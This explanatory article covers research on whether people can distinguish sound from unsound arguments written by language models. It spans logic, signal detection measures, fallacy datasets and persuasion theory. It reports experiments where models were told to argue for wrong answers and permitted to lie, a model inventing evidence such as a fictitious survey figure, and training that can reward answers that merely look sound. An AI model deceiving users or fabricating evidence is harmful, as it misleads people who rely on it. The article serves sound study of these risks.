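# Can readers tell sound AI-written arguments from unsound ones?

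## What does it mean to tell a sound argument from an unsound one?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learn from a huge body of text how to produce more of it. They can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, including a false one. People read such arguments when they ask a chatbot about a diagnosis, a physics problem or a moral dilemma, usually because they do not know the answer. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and AI have tested whether people in that position accept good arguments more often than bad ones. Understanding those experiments requires some terms from logic to describe what a good argument is, and some from psychology to describe what counts as recognising one.

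Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, or piece of a word, by adjusting the model's internal numbers over a very large number of examples. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and further training pushes the LLM towards answers that the second model would score highly. Human judgment of arguments therefore affects how the models turn out as well as how people use them. If raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, the training rewards both.

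A researcher can make a model argue for a chosen side by instructing it to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one of two possible answers to a reasoning question and told it to persuade a participant of that answer in a chat of up to five minutes. They allowed the model to lie and forbade it to change sides. They also told it that the participant had agreed to some deception and would learn the right answer afterwards. Because the researchers pick the side, the same model can defend the right answer in one conversation and the wrong one in the next, in a similar style and at a similar length.

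### Arguments, validity and soundness

In logic, an argument is a series of claims in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. An example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Validity and Soundness* has two premises, that Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn and that she does not own a Honda, and the conclusion that she owns a Saturn. This argument is valid, which means that its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can have false premises, as in "All toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines."

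A sound deductive argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is always true. An argument can be valid and have a true conclusion but still be unsound. For example, one might argue that all tigers are mammals and no mammal has scales, so no tiger has scales. The conclusion is true and follows from the premises, but the argument is unsound because pangolins are mammals with scales, which makes the second premise false. A false premise is easy to overlook when the argument is valid and its conclusion is true.

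Most arguments outside a logic class are inductive, meaning that their premises give some grounds for the conclusion but don't guarantee it. If a bus has come on time every weekday this year, that is a good reason to expect it on time tomorrow, but it may still break down. Logicians use "valid" and "sound" only for deductive arguments and call inductive ones strong or weak, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Basic Logic Terminology* explains. For essays and chat messages, it is more convenient to use "sound" more widely and also apply it to a non-deductive argument whose premises are acceptable and strongly support its conclusion. An argument that is sound in this wider sense can occasionally lead to a false conclusion.

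A fallacy is a recognised pattern of reasoning in which the premises give less support than they seem to. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the working definition of an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". Suppose a government abolishes a fuel tax in spring, unemployment falls in autumn, and a minister concludes that the tax cut caused the fall. The order of events makes the claim somewhat plausible, but new machinery or foreign demand could explain the drop equally well. Philosophers disagree about how to define both fallacies in general and many of the individual ones. C. L. Hamblin, quoted in a teaching text from Oklahoma State University, found that the tradition since Aristotle describes a fallacious argument as one that seems valid but is not.

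Begging the question does not fit that older idea. If a premise restates the conclusion in other words, the argument is valid, because the premise guarantees the conclusion. If the conclusion is also true, the argument is sound in the strict sense. Yet it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. An argument can therefore be strictly sound without being worth accepting, and a reader who rejects a circular argument for a true claim has made no mistake.

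### Good and bad reasoning, true and false conclusions

Jones and colleagues asked participants several questions, including whether a bathtub full to the brim, with a large block of ice floating in it, overflows when the ice melts. It does not, because a kilogram of ice takes up about 1.09 litres, of which one litre lies below the surface, and it melts into one litre of water. The table gives four short arguments about this tub, written for illustration. "Good reasoning" here means only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

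| | True conclusion: no overflow | False conclusion: overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water. Melting leaves the weight unchanged. So the meltwater exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the surface, and the tub does not overflow. | When the ice melts, the part above the surface joins the water, while the part below takes up as much room as before. Any added volume makes a full tub overflow. So the tub overflows. |
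| Bad reasoning | Water takes up less room than ice. So the level falls as the ice melts, and the tub does not overflow. | Melting glaciers raise the sea. So melting ice raises the water in the tub, and the tub overflows. |

Only the argument about the weight of the displaced water is sound. The argument for an overflow is valid but has a false premise, because the submerged ice shrinks as it melts, leaving just enough room for the meltwater from the ice above the surface. The glacier argument has a true premise but relies on a bad analogy, because glaciers rest on land and floating ice does not. The argument that the level falls leaves out the ice above the surface, although its conclusion that the water won't overflow is correct.

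That last case is the main source of difficulty in studies of readers. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* gives examples showing that invalid arguments can have any mix of true and false premises and conclusions. Logic rules out only one combination, a valid argument with true premises and a false conclusion. So finding a flaw in an argument doesn't justify rejecting its conclusion, and knowing that the conclusion is true reveals very little about the argument. Someone who believes the mistaken claim about the falling water level gets the right answer about the tub but fails to spot a bad argument.

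### Persuasion, ratings and discrimination

Studies in this area measure several different things, and results about one are often mistaken for results about another. One is persuasion, the movement of a reader's belief or answer towards the position argued for, whether or not that position is right. Jones and colleagues measured it by whether participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer and by how far their confidence moved. They scored confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's answer) and halved the movement. A participant who went from 40% confident in the opposite answer to 60% confident in the adviser's would move from −40 to +60, which counts as a change of 50 points.

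People who are unsure may also switch answers for no particular reason. For conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant, the researchers therefore compared how often participants switched with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence from 0 to 1. By chance, a participant with no confidence would switch half the time, one at 0.4 would switch 30% of the time, and one who was certain would never switch.

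Readers can rate an argument as strong or convincing without changing their minds, perhaps because they already agreed or know a better argument on the other side. Ratings also differ in what they measure. At the end of their experiments, Jones and colleagues asked participants how persuasive and likeable the adviser was, how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and how often it said incorrect things. These questions rate the adviser across several conversations, so the answers do not show which of its arguments participants thought were good.

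Discrimination is the degree to which a reader accepts sound arguments more often than unsound ones. To measure it, a study has to include both kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the general problem with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 faces again, and answers "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but we can't tell whether the person has an excellent memory or would say yes to any face. Likewise, if an experiment contains only fallacious arguments and readers reject most of them, they may be skilled at finding flaws, or they may reject most arguments of any kind.

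Many experiments on AI persuasion compare true and false claims instead of sound and unsound arguments. They measure the truth advantage, the extra persuasion gained by arguing for a true claim. If a model persuaded 70% of readers when it defended the right answer and 50% when it defended the wrong one, the truth advantage would be 20 percentage points. One reason to expect a truth advantage, according to Jones and colleagues, is that a speaker who defends a falsehood may fall into contradictions or rely on faulty reasoning that a listener can detect.

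A truth advantage is evidence of discrimination, but it is not the same thing. Arguments for true claims can be bad, like the one about the falling water level, and a reader who correctly rejects such an argument lowers the truth advantage. Jones and colleagues also point to a confound in experiments with LLMs. The true answer is normally the one the model would give if asked neutrally, so an apparent advantage for truth might be an advantage for the model's default answer.

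### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

How often a reader accepts sound and unsound arguments depends on both their ability to tell the two apart and their general readiness to accept arguments, called acceptance bias. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these two factors. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts.

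In this theory, each argument produces some degree of conviction in the reader, who accepts it if the conviction exceeds a threshold called the criterion. A reader with some skill finds sound arguments more convincing on average, but conviction varies within each kind, so some unsound arguments are more convincing than some sound ones. Let H be the proportion of sound arguments that the reader accepts and F the proportion of unsound ones. H and F both rise when the criterion is lowered and fall when it is raised, so to raise H and lower F together, the reader has to get better at telling the arguments apart.

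The usual model gives each range the shape of a normal, or bell, curve and assumes that both curves have the same standard deviation. Take that standard deviation as the unit of measurement, put the average unsound argument at 0 and the average sound argument at d′, and call the criterion k. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The share of unsound arguments above the criterion then gives z(F) = −k, and the share of sound ones gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

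d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the measure of discrimination. A value of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart at all, and larger values mean better discrimination. Acceptance bias is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reader with a negative c is biased toward accepting arguments, and one with a positive c is biased toward rejecting them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, caution that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses the interpretation.

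Ada, Ben and Cora are imaginary readers. Ada accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, Ben accepts 50% and 30%, and Cora accepts 95% of both. For Ada, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.60) about 0.25, so her d′ is about 0.59 and her c about −0.55. The last column of the table uses a formula that Stanislaw and Todorov give to convert d′ into the share of pairs in which a reader would correctly pick the sound argument, if each sound argument were shown beside an unsound one. A reader who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

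| Reader | H | F | d′ | c | Correct choices between paired arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 66% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Cora | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 | 50% |

Ada and Ben are about equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and neither is very good at it. Ada accepts arguments readily, while Ben is hard to convince. If a study counted only accepted fallacies, Ben would look twice as discerning, because he accepts 30% of them and Ada accepts 60%. Cora accepts more sound arguments than anyone else, so she would rank first in a study that contained only sound arguments, even though she cannot tell the two kinds apart at all.

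Stanislaw and Todorov list the simple difference between H and F, calculated without the z function, among the measures that mix ability with bias, along with the proportion of correct answers. The difference is 20 points for both Ada and Ben, which is close to the right comparison. But it is also 20 points for a reader who accepts 99% of sound arguments and 79% of unsound ones, and that reader's d′ is about 1.52. The same problem can affect comparisons of truth advantages in percentage points between two experiments whose participants differ in how persuadable they are overall.

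If the curves are not normal or differ in spread, d′ changes with the reader's criterion. Researchers can detect this with graded answers, such as a scale from "certainly unsound" to "certainly sound", but not with yes-or-no answers alone. In a small experiment, a reader may also accept all ten sound arguments, which makes H = 1 and z(H) infinite. One common correction adds half an acceptance to each count and one argument to each total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

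A positive d′ also doesn't show how the reader told the arguments apart. People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which is known as belief bias. If the sound arguments in a study have the more believable conclusions, this bias alone will produce a good score. H and F also depend on the researcher having classified the arguments correctly, and the tiger example shows that even an argument from an encyclopedia of philosophy can be misclassified.

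## How can a study establish that an argument is unsound?

To measure how often readers accept sound and unsound arguments, researchers first need to classify each argument as one or the other. The standard they use is the study's ground truth. They can check some arguments using logic and others against a textbook answer. For many arguments, they rely on the judgment of experts or paid annotators, who often disagree.

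### Questions with an answer key

Most researchers who study AI persuasion choose a question with a settled answer and instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer, as Jones and colleagues did with the melting ice. Nobody then has to judge the individual arguments. A deductive argument with a false conclusion must be unsound, but an inductive argument can be sound and still have a false conclusion, like the prediction about the punctual bus. Knowing the right answer also doesn't establish whether the arguments for it are sound, and some may be as bad as the one about the falling water level.

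An answer key also doesn't show whether an unsound argument contains bad reasoning or a false premise. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset called LoFa, for which the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote arguments for false answers to 1,952 factual questions. One of the false claims is that silicon is more abundant than oxygen in the Earth's crust. Some of the reasoning for it is visibly poor, such as an inference from the sand of the Sahara to the whole crust. But the model also invented evidence, including a "Granite Analysis Project" that supposedly found the crust to be 55.4% silicon. A careful reader can notice that one desert is a small sample, but can't learn the correct percentage just by reading carefully, so a study that uses such arguments partly tests what its readers already know.

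### The truth of the conclusion as a confound

The main weakness of these studies is that they vary whether the conclusion is true but don't measure the quality of the reasoning. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments for right answers and 100 for wrong ones, and 90 of the first group and 25 of the second are well reasoned. A reader who judged only the reasoning, and judged it perfectly, would accept 90% of the first group and 25% of the second, a truth advantage of 65 points. A reader who judged only whether the conclusion seemed likely, and was right 80% of the time, would accept 80% and 20%. This reader's truth advantage would be 60 points, nearly as high, without any ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

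A model's reasoning probably gets worse when it defends a falsehood. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to write arguments and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether they were logically sound. On debatable topics such as assisted suicide, Gemini approved 92% of GPT-4's arguments and 94% of DeepSeek-V3's. When the two models had to defend false answers to factual questions, it approved only 9% and 25%. "Sound" can't have its strict meaning here, since the answers were false. Gemini may also have marked some arguments down for their false conclusions rather than their reasoning, which is the same confound again. Still, the gap is large enough that researchers shouldn't assume that arguments for right and wrong answers are equally well reasoned.

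Shen and colleagues tested whether models give in to fallacies. Before showing a model any argument, they presented the false claim on its own and stopped the trial if the model accepted it. This made a later change of answer less likely to be mere agreement with whatever the other party asserted, and the same check would be useful in human studies. They did not include a comparison in which the model read an equally long argument without a fallacy. The change could still come from the invented evidence rather than the fallacy, or from persistence, since each model faced up to three arguments in a row.

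### Planting one flaw in a sound argument

A researcher can remove the confound by writing two versions of an argument that have the same conclusion and differ in only one step. The pair below, written for illustration, is about an imaginary region, so readers can take the premises as given.

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Sound | A region drew lots to pick 100 of its 200 main roads for speed cameras. The next year, accidents fell by 30% on the roads with cameras and by 5% on the others. So the cameras probably prevented accidents. |
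| Flawed | A region picked the 100 of its 200 main roads with the most accidents that year for speed cameras. The next year, accidents fell by 30% on the roads with cameras and by 5% on the others. So the cameras probably prevented accidents. |

The number of accidents on a road depends partly on luck. The roads with the worst record in any one year include many that were unlucky, and those will usually have fewer accidents the next year with or without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean. Luck is therefore a good explanation of the difference in the flawed version, but a poor one when the groups are chosen by drawing lots, because that spreads the unlucky roads over both groups.

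If readers shown the sound version accept the conclusion more often than a separate group shown the flawed version, neither prior beliefs about speed cameras nor the length of the text can explain the difference. But drawing lots sounds scientific, and some readers may like it without knowing why it matters. A third version could test for this by having the region draw lots for something irrelevant, such as which company supplies the cameras.

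Matched pairs measure only how well readers detect the flaws the researcher thought to plant. A model arguing for a wrong answer may make subtler mistakes, or several at once. The original argument also has to be sound, and the soundness of an inductive argument is a matter of degree. The flawed version of the camera argument still gives its conclusion some support, since 30% might be more than chance would produce. Calling one version clearly weaker is therefore safer than calling one good and the other worthless.

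### Validity and absurdity

Formal logic gives the firmest ground truth available. Once someone has written a simple argument in symbols, a truth table or a computer can show whether its form allows true premises and a false conclusion. Writing it in symbols is harder because people leave premises unstated. Adding the premise "if all this is true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid, so whoever fills in the missing premises partly decides whether the argument counts as valid.

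Validity is also the wrong test for most everyday arguments. In *MAFALDA*, a collection of fallacious texts, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition makes every inductive argument a fallacy, including the sound one about speed cameras. It also excludes circular arguments, which are valid, even though *MAFALDA* lists circular reasoning as a fallacy, with the example "We know God exists because he made everything."

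A researcher can attach an absurd reason to a claim, for example that people should keep their promises because Tuesday comes after Monday. Nobody will dispute that this is a bad argument, so the method works even for moral claims. But it is a very easy test, and readers who reject absurd reasons may still accept the fallacies that a fluent writer would actually use.

### Fallacy labels and how far annotators agree

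For arguments from real life, researchers usually need people to apply labels such as "false dilemma" or "ad hominem", an attack on a person instead of their argument. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, a widely used dataset of 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy. Most came from three quiz websites for students and the rest from other teaching material. Most of the labels therefore come from whoever wrote the quizzes, and the examples tend to be short and obvious, like "Everyone should like coffee: 95% of teachers do!" For its human study, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) sampled 40 arguments of each type from LOGIC. Since LOGIC contains only fallacies, anyone who wants to measure whether readers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones has to find sound arguments elsewhere and make sure that they don't differ from the fallacies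 in some other way, such as length or topic.

When several people label the same texts, researchers can measure how far they agree. Two annotators who guess will agree some of the time, and Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call half of the arguments fallacious at random, they will agree on about 50% of them. If they instead agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Krippendorff's α (alpha) works similarly for any number of annotators, and γ (gamma) also accounts for whether they marked the same passage. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

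The first four rows of the table show figures that Helwe and colleagues collected from four earlier projects. The fifth row comes from *Flee the Flaw* (2024), for which annotators described how the reasoning goes wrong in 400 arguments from LOGIC. The last row comes from *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), for which two annotators marked about 11,000 passages in 1,440 social media posts.

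| What the annotators had to identify | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem attacks in an online forum | κ | 0.79 |
| Eight fallacies in Reddit posts, one at a time | κ | 0.38 to 0.64, depending on the fallacy |
| Fallacies in American political debates | α | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Passages with propaganda techniques in news articles | γ | 0.26, or 0.60 after reconciling differences |
| How the reasoning fails in LOGIC arguments | α | 0.54 |
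| Ad hominem passages in social media posts | γ | 0.67 |

Agreement between annotators is mostly moderate, though the measures and tasks differ too much to rank the results. It is highest for ad hominem attacks, which are easy to recognise from the wording. The Reddit posts had an average κ of about 0.52, which would mean that two annotators agreed on roughly 76% of arguments if each called half of them fallacious.

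Labelling errors make readers look worse than they are. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.09. If one label in ten is wrong in each group, the reader accepts 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of the arguments labelled sound and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44% of those labelled unsound. The measured d′ is then 0.86.

### Error or real ambiguity?

Some disagreement between annotators is plainly due to error. In the propaganda project, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their differences, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from oversights or different readings of the instructions. Part of the rise may also have come from annotators deferring to each other.

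Other disagreements come from differing definitions. According to *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of fallacious news comments, some researchers define an appeal to authority as citing a false authority, while others include citing a genuine one without supporting evidence. A comment that quotes a real epidemiologist but gives no data would be a fallacy only under the second definition, so two datasets could label it differently even if no annotator made a mistake.

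Helwe and colleagues argue that several fallacy labels can be equally correct for the same argument. One of their examples is the argument that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one in New Hampshire. One annotator may think the first victory has nothing to do with the second and call this false causality. Another may think that winning brings publicity, but call it an oversimplification because other factors matter too. Both think the argument is bad. This kind of disagreement is therefore harmless in a study that only has to establish whether arguments are sound, and agreement figures for fallacy types understate how reliable the labels are for that purpose.

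Disagreement about whether a passage contains a fallacy at all is more serious. One annotator may read "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a reasonable warning, while another, who knows that the disease does not spread through contaminated surfaces, may read it as an appeal to fear. Helwe and colleagues' labelling scheme allows "no fallacy" as one of several acceptable labels for such a passage. Researchers studying human readers could use the same scheme to exclude these passages, since they could not mark a reader's answer fairly. The remaining arguments would have more trustworthy labels but would be easier to judge than the arguments people usually meet.

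Ratings of overall quality raise the same problem. Wachsmuth and colleagues produced a dataset in 2017 with separate ratings for different aspects of argument quality. An argument may be effective for one audience and weak for another, so two raters can give it different scores without either being wrong. High agreement would not establish soundness either, because raters might all be persuaded by the same mistake.

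### Could language models supply the labels?

If models could label arguments reliably, researchers could check thousands of them with little effort. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets, including LOGIC and Wachsmuth and colleagues' ratings. They scored most tasks by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

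Models did well when they only had to detect ad hominem attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scoring 0.87. In a closer analysis of three other models, Llama 3.3 70B was the best at sorting LOGIC's examples into the 13 types, with a score of 0.51. Random choice would score about 0.08 if the types were equally common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 at rating Wachsmuth and colleagues' arguments as low, average or high in quality, where guessing would score about 0.33. Some models also strongly favored one answer. When asked whether the first of two arguments was better or worse than the second, Mistral 22B answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases.

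These scores probably understate what models can do now. The newest closed model in ArgBench, GPT-4.1, came out in 2025, and the test conditions lowered some models' scores. Qwen3 32B fell from 0.40 to 0.21 on LOGIC when told to reason step by step, but Ajjour and colleagues limited answers on such tasks to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across the reasoning tasks, it reached that limit before finishing in 78% of cases, and the researchers then gave it a random label as its answer. A better model also can't score much higher if the labels used for scoring are doubtful, because it will lose points whenever it disagrees with a quiz writer's mistake.

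LoFa reports a more favourable result on an easier task. DeepSeek-R1 checked which of ten fallacies each argument contained, and its answers matched those of a five-person expert panel more than 95% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 had also written the arguments, each around one intended fallacy, and its instructions for the check did not allow the answer "no fallacy". The result shows that a model can name a deliberately inserted fallacy, but not that it can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. A proper test would include sound arguments, such as the unaltered halves of matched pairs, and would use one model to write the arguments and another to check them. Until a model passes such a test, its labels are better used to find doubtful cases for human experts than to replace them.

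### Moral and philosophical questions

Most moral and philosophical questions have no answer key, and a fallacy label can rest on an unstated philosophical position. LOGIC includes the argument that killing an innocent human being is immoral, fetuses are innocent human beings, and therefore killing fetuses is immoral. Jin and colleagues list it under equivocation, the fallacy of using a word in two senses. The label is correct if "human being" means a person with a right to life in the first premise and a member of the species in the second. If it has the same meaning in both, the argument is valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Much of the dispute about abortion is over which reading is right, so a study that marked readers wrong for accepting the argument would be taking a side.

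Another LOGIC example, which Ajjour and colleagues reproduce, argues that right and wrong are objective by mentioning the torture of babies for fun. Its label is "appeal to emotion", and Llama 3.3 70B lost a point for calling it a false dilemma. But a philosopher could restate it as a valid argument: if nothing is objectively wrong, then torturing babies isn't objectively wrong; but torturing babies is objectively wrong, so something is. A sceptic would accept the logic but deny the premise that torturing babies is objectively wrong.

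A study could use expert opinion in place of an answer key. For example, researchers could look for consensus in the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views on many disputed questions. A bare majority would not be enough, because a study that counted a view held by 60% of philosophers as correct would mark the other 40% wrong. Even near-unanimity about a conclusion is little evidence about the arguments for it, since philosophers can accept the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. It would be more useful to ask philosophers whether a particular argument works, and to include both those who accept its conclusion and those who reject it.

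Researchers can also test whether an argument is valid without judging whether its premises are true. For example, someone might argue that if an act causes suffering, it is wrong, that this lie caused no suffering, and that it was therefore not wrong. Philosophers of every school can agree that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the lie might be wrong for another reason. But serious moral disagreements are usually about premises, which this method doesn't test.

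Some arguments have a standard refutation that even people who share the conclusion accept. One example is the argument that cultures disagree about morality, so there is no moral truth. People have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, but it still has a shape. A moral relativist can concede this and look for a better argument. Such cases come closest to real philosophical reasoning, but the researcher would count as fooled a reader who silently repaired the argument by adding a premise, such as that moral disagreements would persist even if everyone knew all the facts.

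Finally, a researcher can choose narrow problems on which rival theories agree. Newcomb's problem would not qualify, because evidential and causal decision theory disagree about it. In this problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking one. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can cause matters. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so the theory recommends taking both, which always yields $1,000 more.

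If a coin toss, instead of a prediction, decided whether to fill the closed box, taking one box would be worth $500,000 on average by either theory, and taking both would be worth $501,000. An argument for taking only one box would then be wrong on both theories, at least for someone who simply wants more money. Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset on Newcomb-like decision problems uses such points of agreement. These shared answers provide an answer key within a disputed field, but they bring back the confound between true conclusions and good reasoning, and success on these questions may not carry over to the ones on which the theories differ. For those, a researcher could still create a matched pair by planting an invalid step in an argument and asking philosophers on both sides to confirm that the altered version is worse.

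## What do theories of persuasion predict about weak arguments?

Theories of persuasion from psychology and philosophy, developed long before LLMs, explain the success of weak arguments in different ways. A reader may not examine an argument at all, or may examine it carefully but lack the facts needed to see what is wrong with it. Urging people to read more carefully helps only in the first case.

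### Careful reading and mental shortcuts

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) noted that most persuasion research in the late twentieth century drew on two theories. One of them, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, starts from the fact that nobody can think hard about every message. People who are willing and able to think about an argument take the "central route", and change their minds if their thoughts about the proposal are mostly favourable. Other people take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the writer seems to be an expert or whether most people agree. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most reading falls between them.

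In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe lists the main factors that make careful thought more or less likely. People are more willing to think carefully about an issue if it affects them personally or if they enjoy thinking. Distraction reduces their ability to do so, and prior knowledge of the topic increases it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medical condition may therefore be highly motivated to think about the answer but poorly equipped to judge it.

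Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording proposing that final-year students be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers told half of them that the change might come the following year and the other half that it would come in ten years, too late to affect them. They attributed the proposal either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. One version gave eight strong arguments, such as the claim that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other was equally long but gave eight weak ones, such as the claim that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

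The table shows average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where a higher number means more support. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
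| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam because it was a year away, the strong arguments produced about 1.1 points more support than the weak ones, averaged over the two sources. Among students told it was ten years away, the gap was only about 0.3. The source had a larger effect on this second group. Attributing the arguments to the commission instead of the school class added about 0.7 points to their support, compared with 0.1 in the first group.

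The experiment provides little evidence that weak arguments from an expert persuade people who aren't paying attention. Students in that position averaged 0.25, which was not a statistically significant difference from the group that heard no recording. Only the strong arguments about an exam the following year produced significantly more support than no recording. The experiment is better evidence that uninvolved listeners fail to mark weak arguments down.

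The students also judged the speaker's expertise partly by the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated his qualifications at 7.6 after the strong arguments and 4.9 after the weak ones. Attributing the arguments to the commission rather than the school class made a smaller difference (6.8 against 5.7). A text full of precise statistics may therefore make its author look like an expert, even if a language model invented the statistics.

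The other theory is Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) recall that it grew out of the question of whether people sometimes change their minds by a process easier than scrutinising arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, proposed that people often apply simple rules, or heuristics, such as "experts are usually right". Using these rules takes less effort than examining the arguments but is less reliable, so the theory predicts that people will examine the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

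In her first experiment, students who expected to discuss a topic later responded to how many arguments they read, while the others responded to whether the author was likeable. But neither difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.25). A second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant difference of the kind predicted. Petty and colleagues objected that readers can count arguments without thinking about them, so their own experiment varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number constant.

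The two theories differ over how cues affect people who are thinking carefully. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as thought increases, whereas in Chaiken's model, cues and careful thinking can operate together, and a cue can affect the thinking itself. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) describes an experiment that found this effect. When the task was important and the message ambiguous, the source's credibility changed people's attitudes partly by changing how favourable their thoughts about the message were.

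Both theories predict that a fluent but unsound argument will often persuade readers who make little effort, especially if it seems to come from an expert or is pleasant to read. Chaiken's model gives less reason to expect that more effort will solve the problem, because someone who trusts a chatbot may read its answer closely and still interpret every doubtful step in its favour.

### Is a "strong" argument just a persuasive one?

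Petty and Cacioppo decided which arguments were strong by showing them to other students beforehand and asking the students to think about each one. They called an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly unfavourable ones. They did not use logic or any other independent standard. Their main finding was that strong arguments persuade people who think carefully. O'Keefe objects that this is partly circular, and in 1990 he compared it to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. A strong argument was by definition one that people favoured when they thought about it.

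Despite this objection, the results are good evidence that involvement changes what people respond to. The definition didn't guarantee that the gap between strong and weak arguments would shrink when the exam was ten years away, or that the source would then matter more. The results are much poorer evidence that careful readers can recognise sound reasoning, because the researchers would have classed an unsound argument as strong if it had impressed the students in the pretest.

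O'Keefe himself thought that the strong arguments really were better. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) tested this by having two judges assess 18 arguments about the exam using standard questions from argumentation theory, such as whether an effect might have another explanation. About 25% of the judges' answers counted against the weak arguments and only 3% against the strong ones. But some of the weak arguments also predicted effects that students would not want, such as more anxiety. A student can reject an argument like that without noticing any flaw in its reasoning. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found the same problem in other persuasion studies, where some "weak" arguments worked as arguments against the proposal.

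In their own experiment, the 2002 researchers kept the promised benefits the same but added flaws to the support for them in one version. They told 60 students at the University of Nijmegen about a proposed oral final exam. In the sound version, average grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced such an exam. In the flawed version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, so the tutorials might explain the rise. The source for the claim that the exam had improved teaching was the education ministry in the sound version and a teacher in the flawed one.

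The flaws had no detectable effect on attitudes, even among students who would have to take the exam. With only 15 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws. Some students may have noticed a flaw without writing about it, but few probably gave it much weight.

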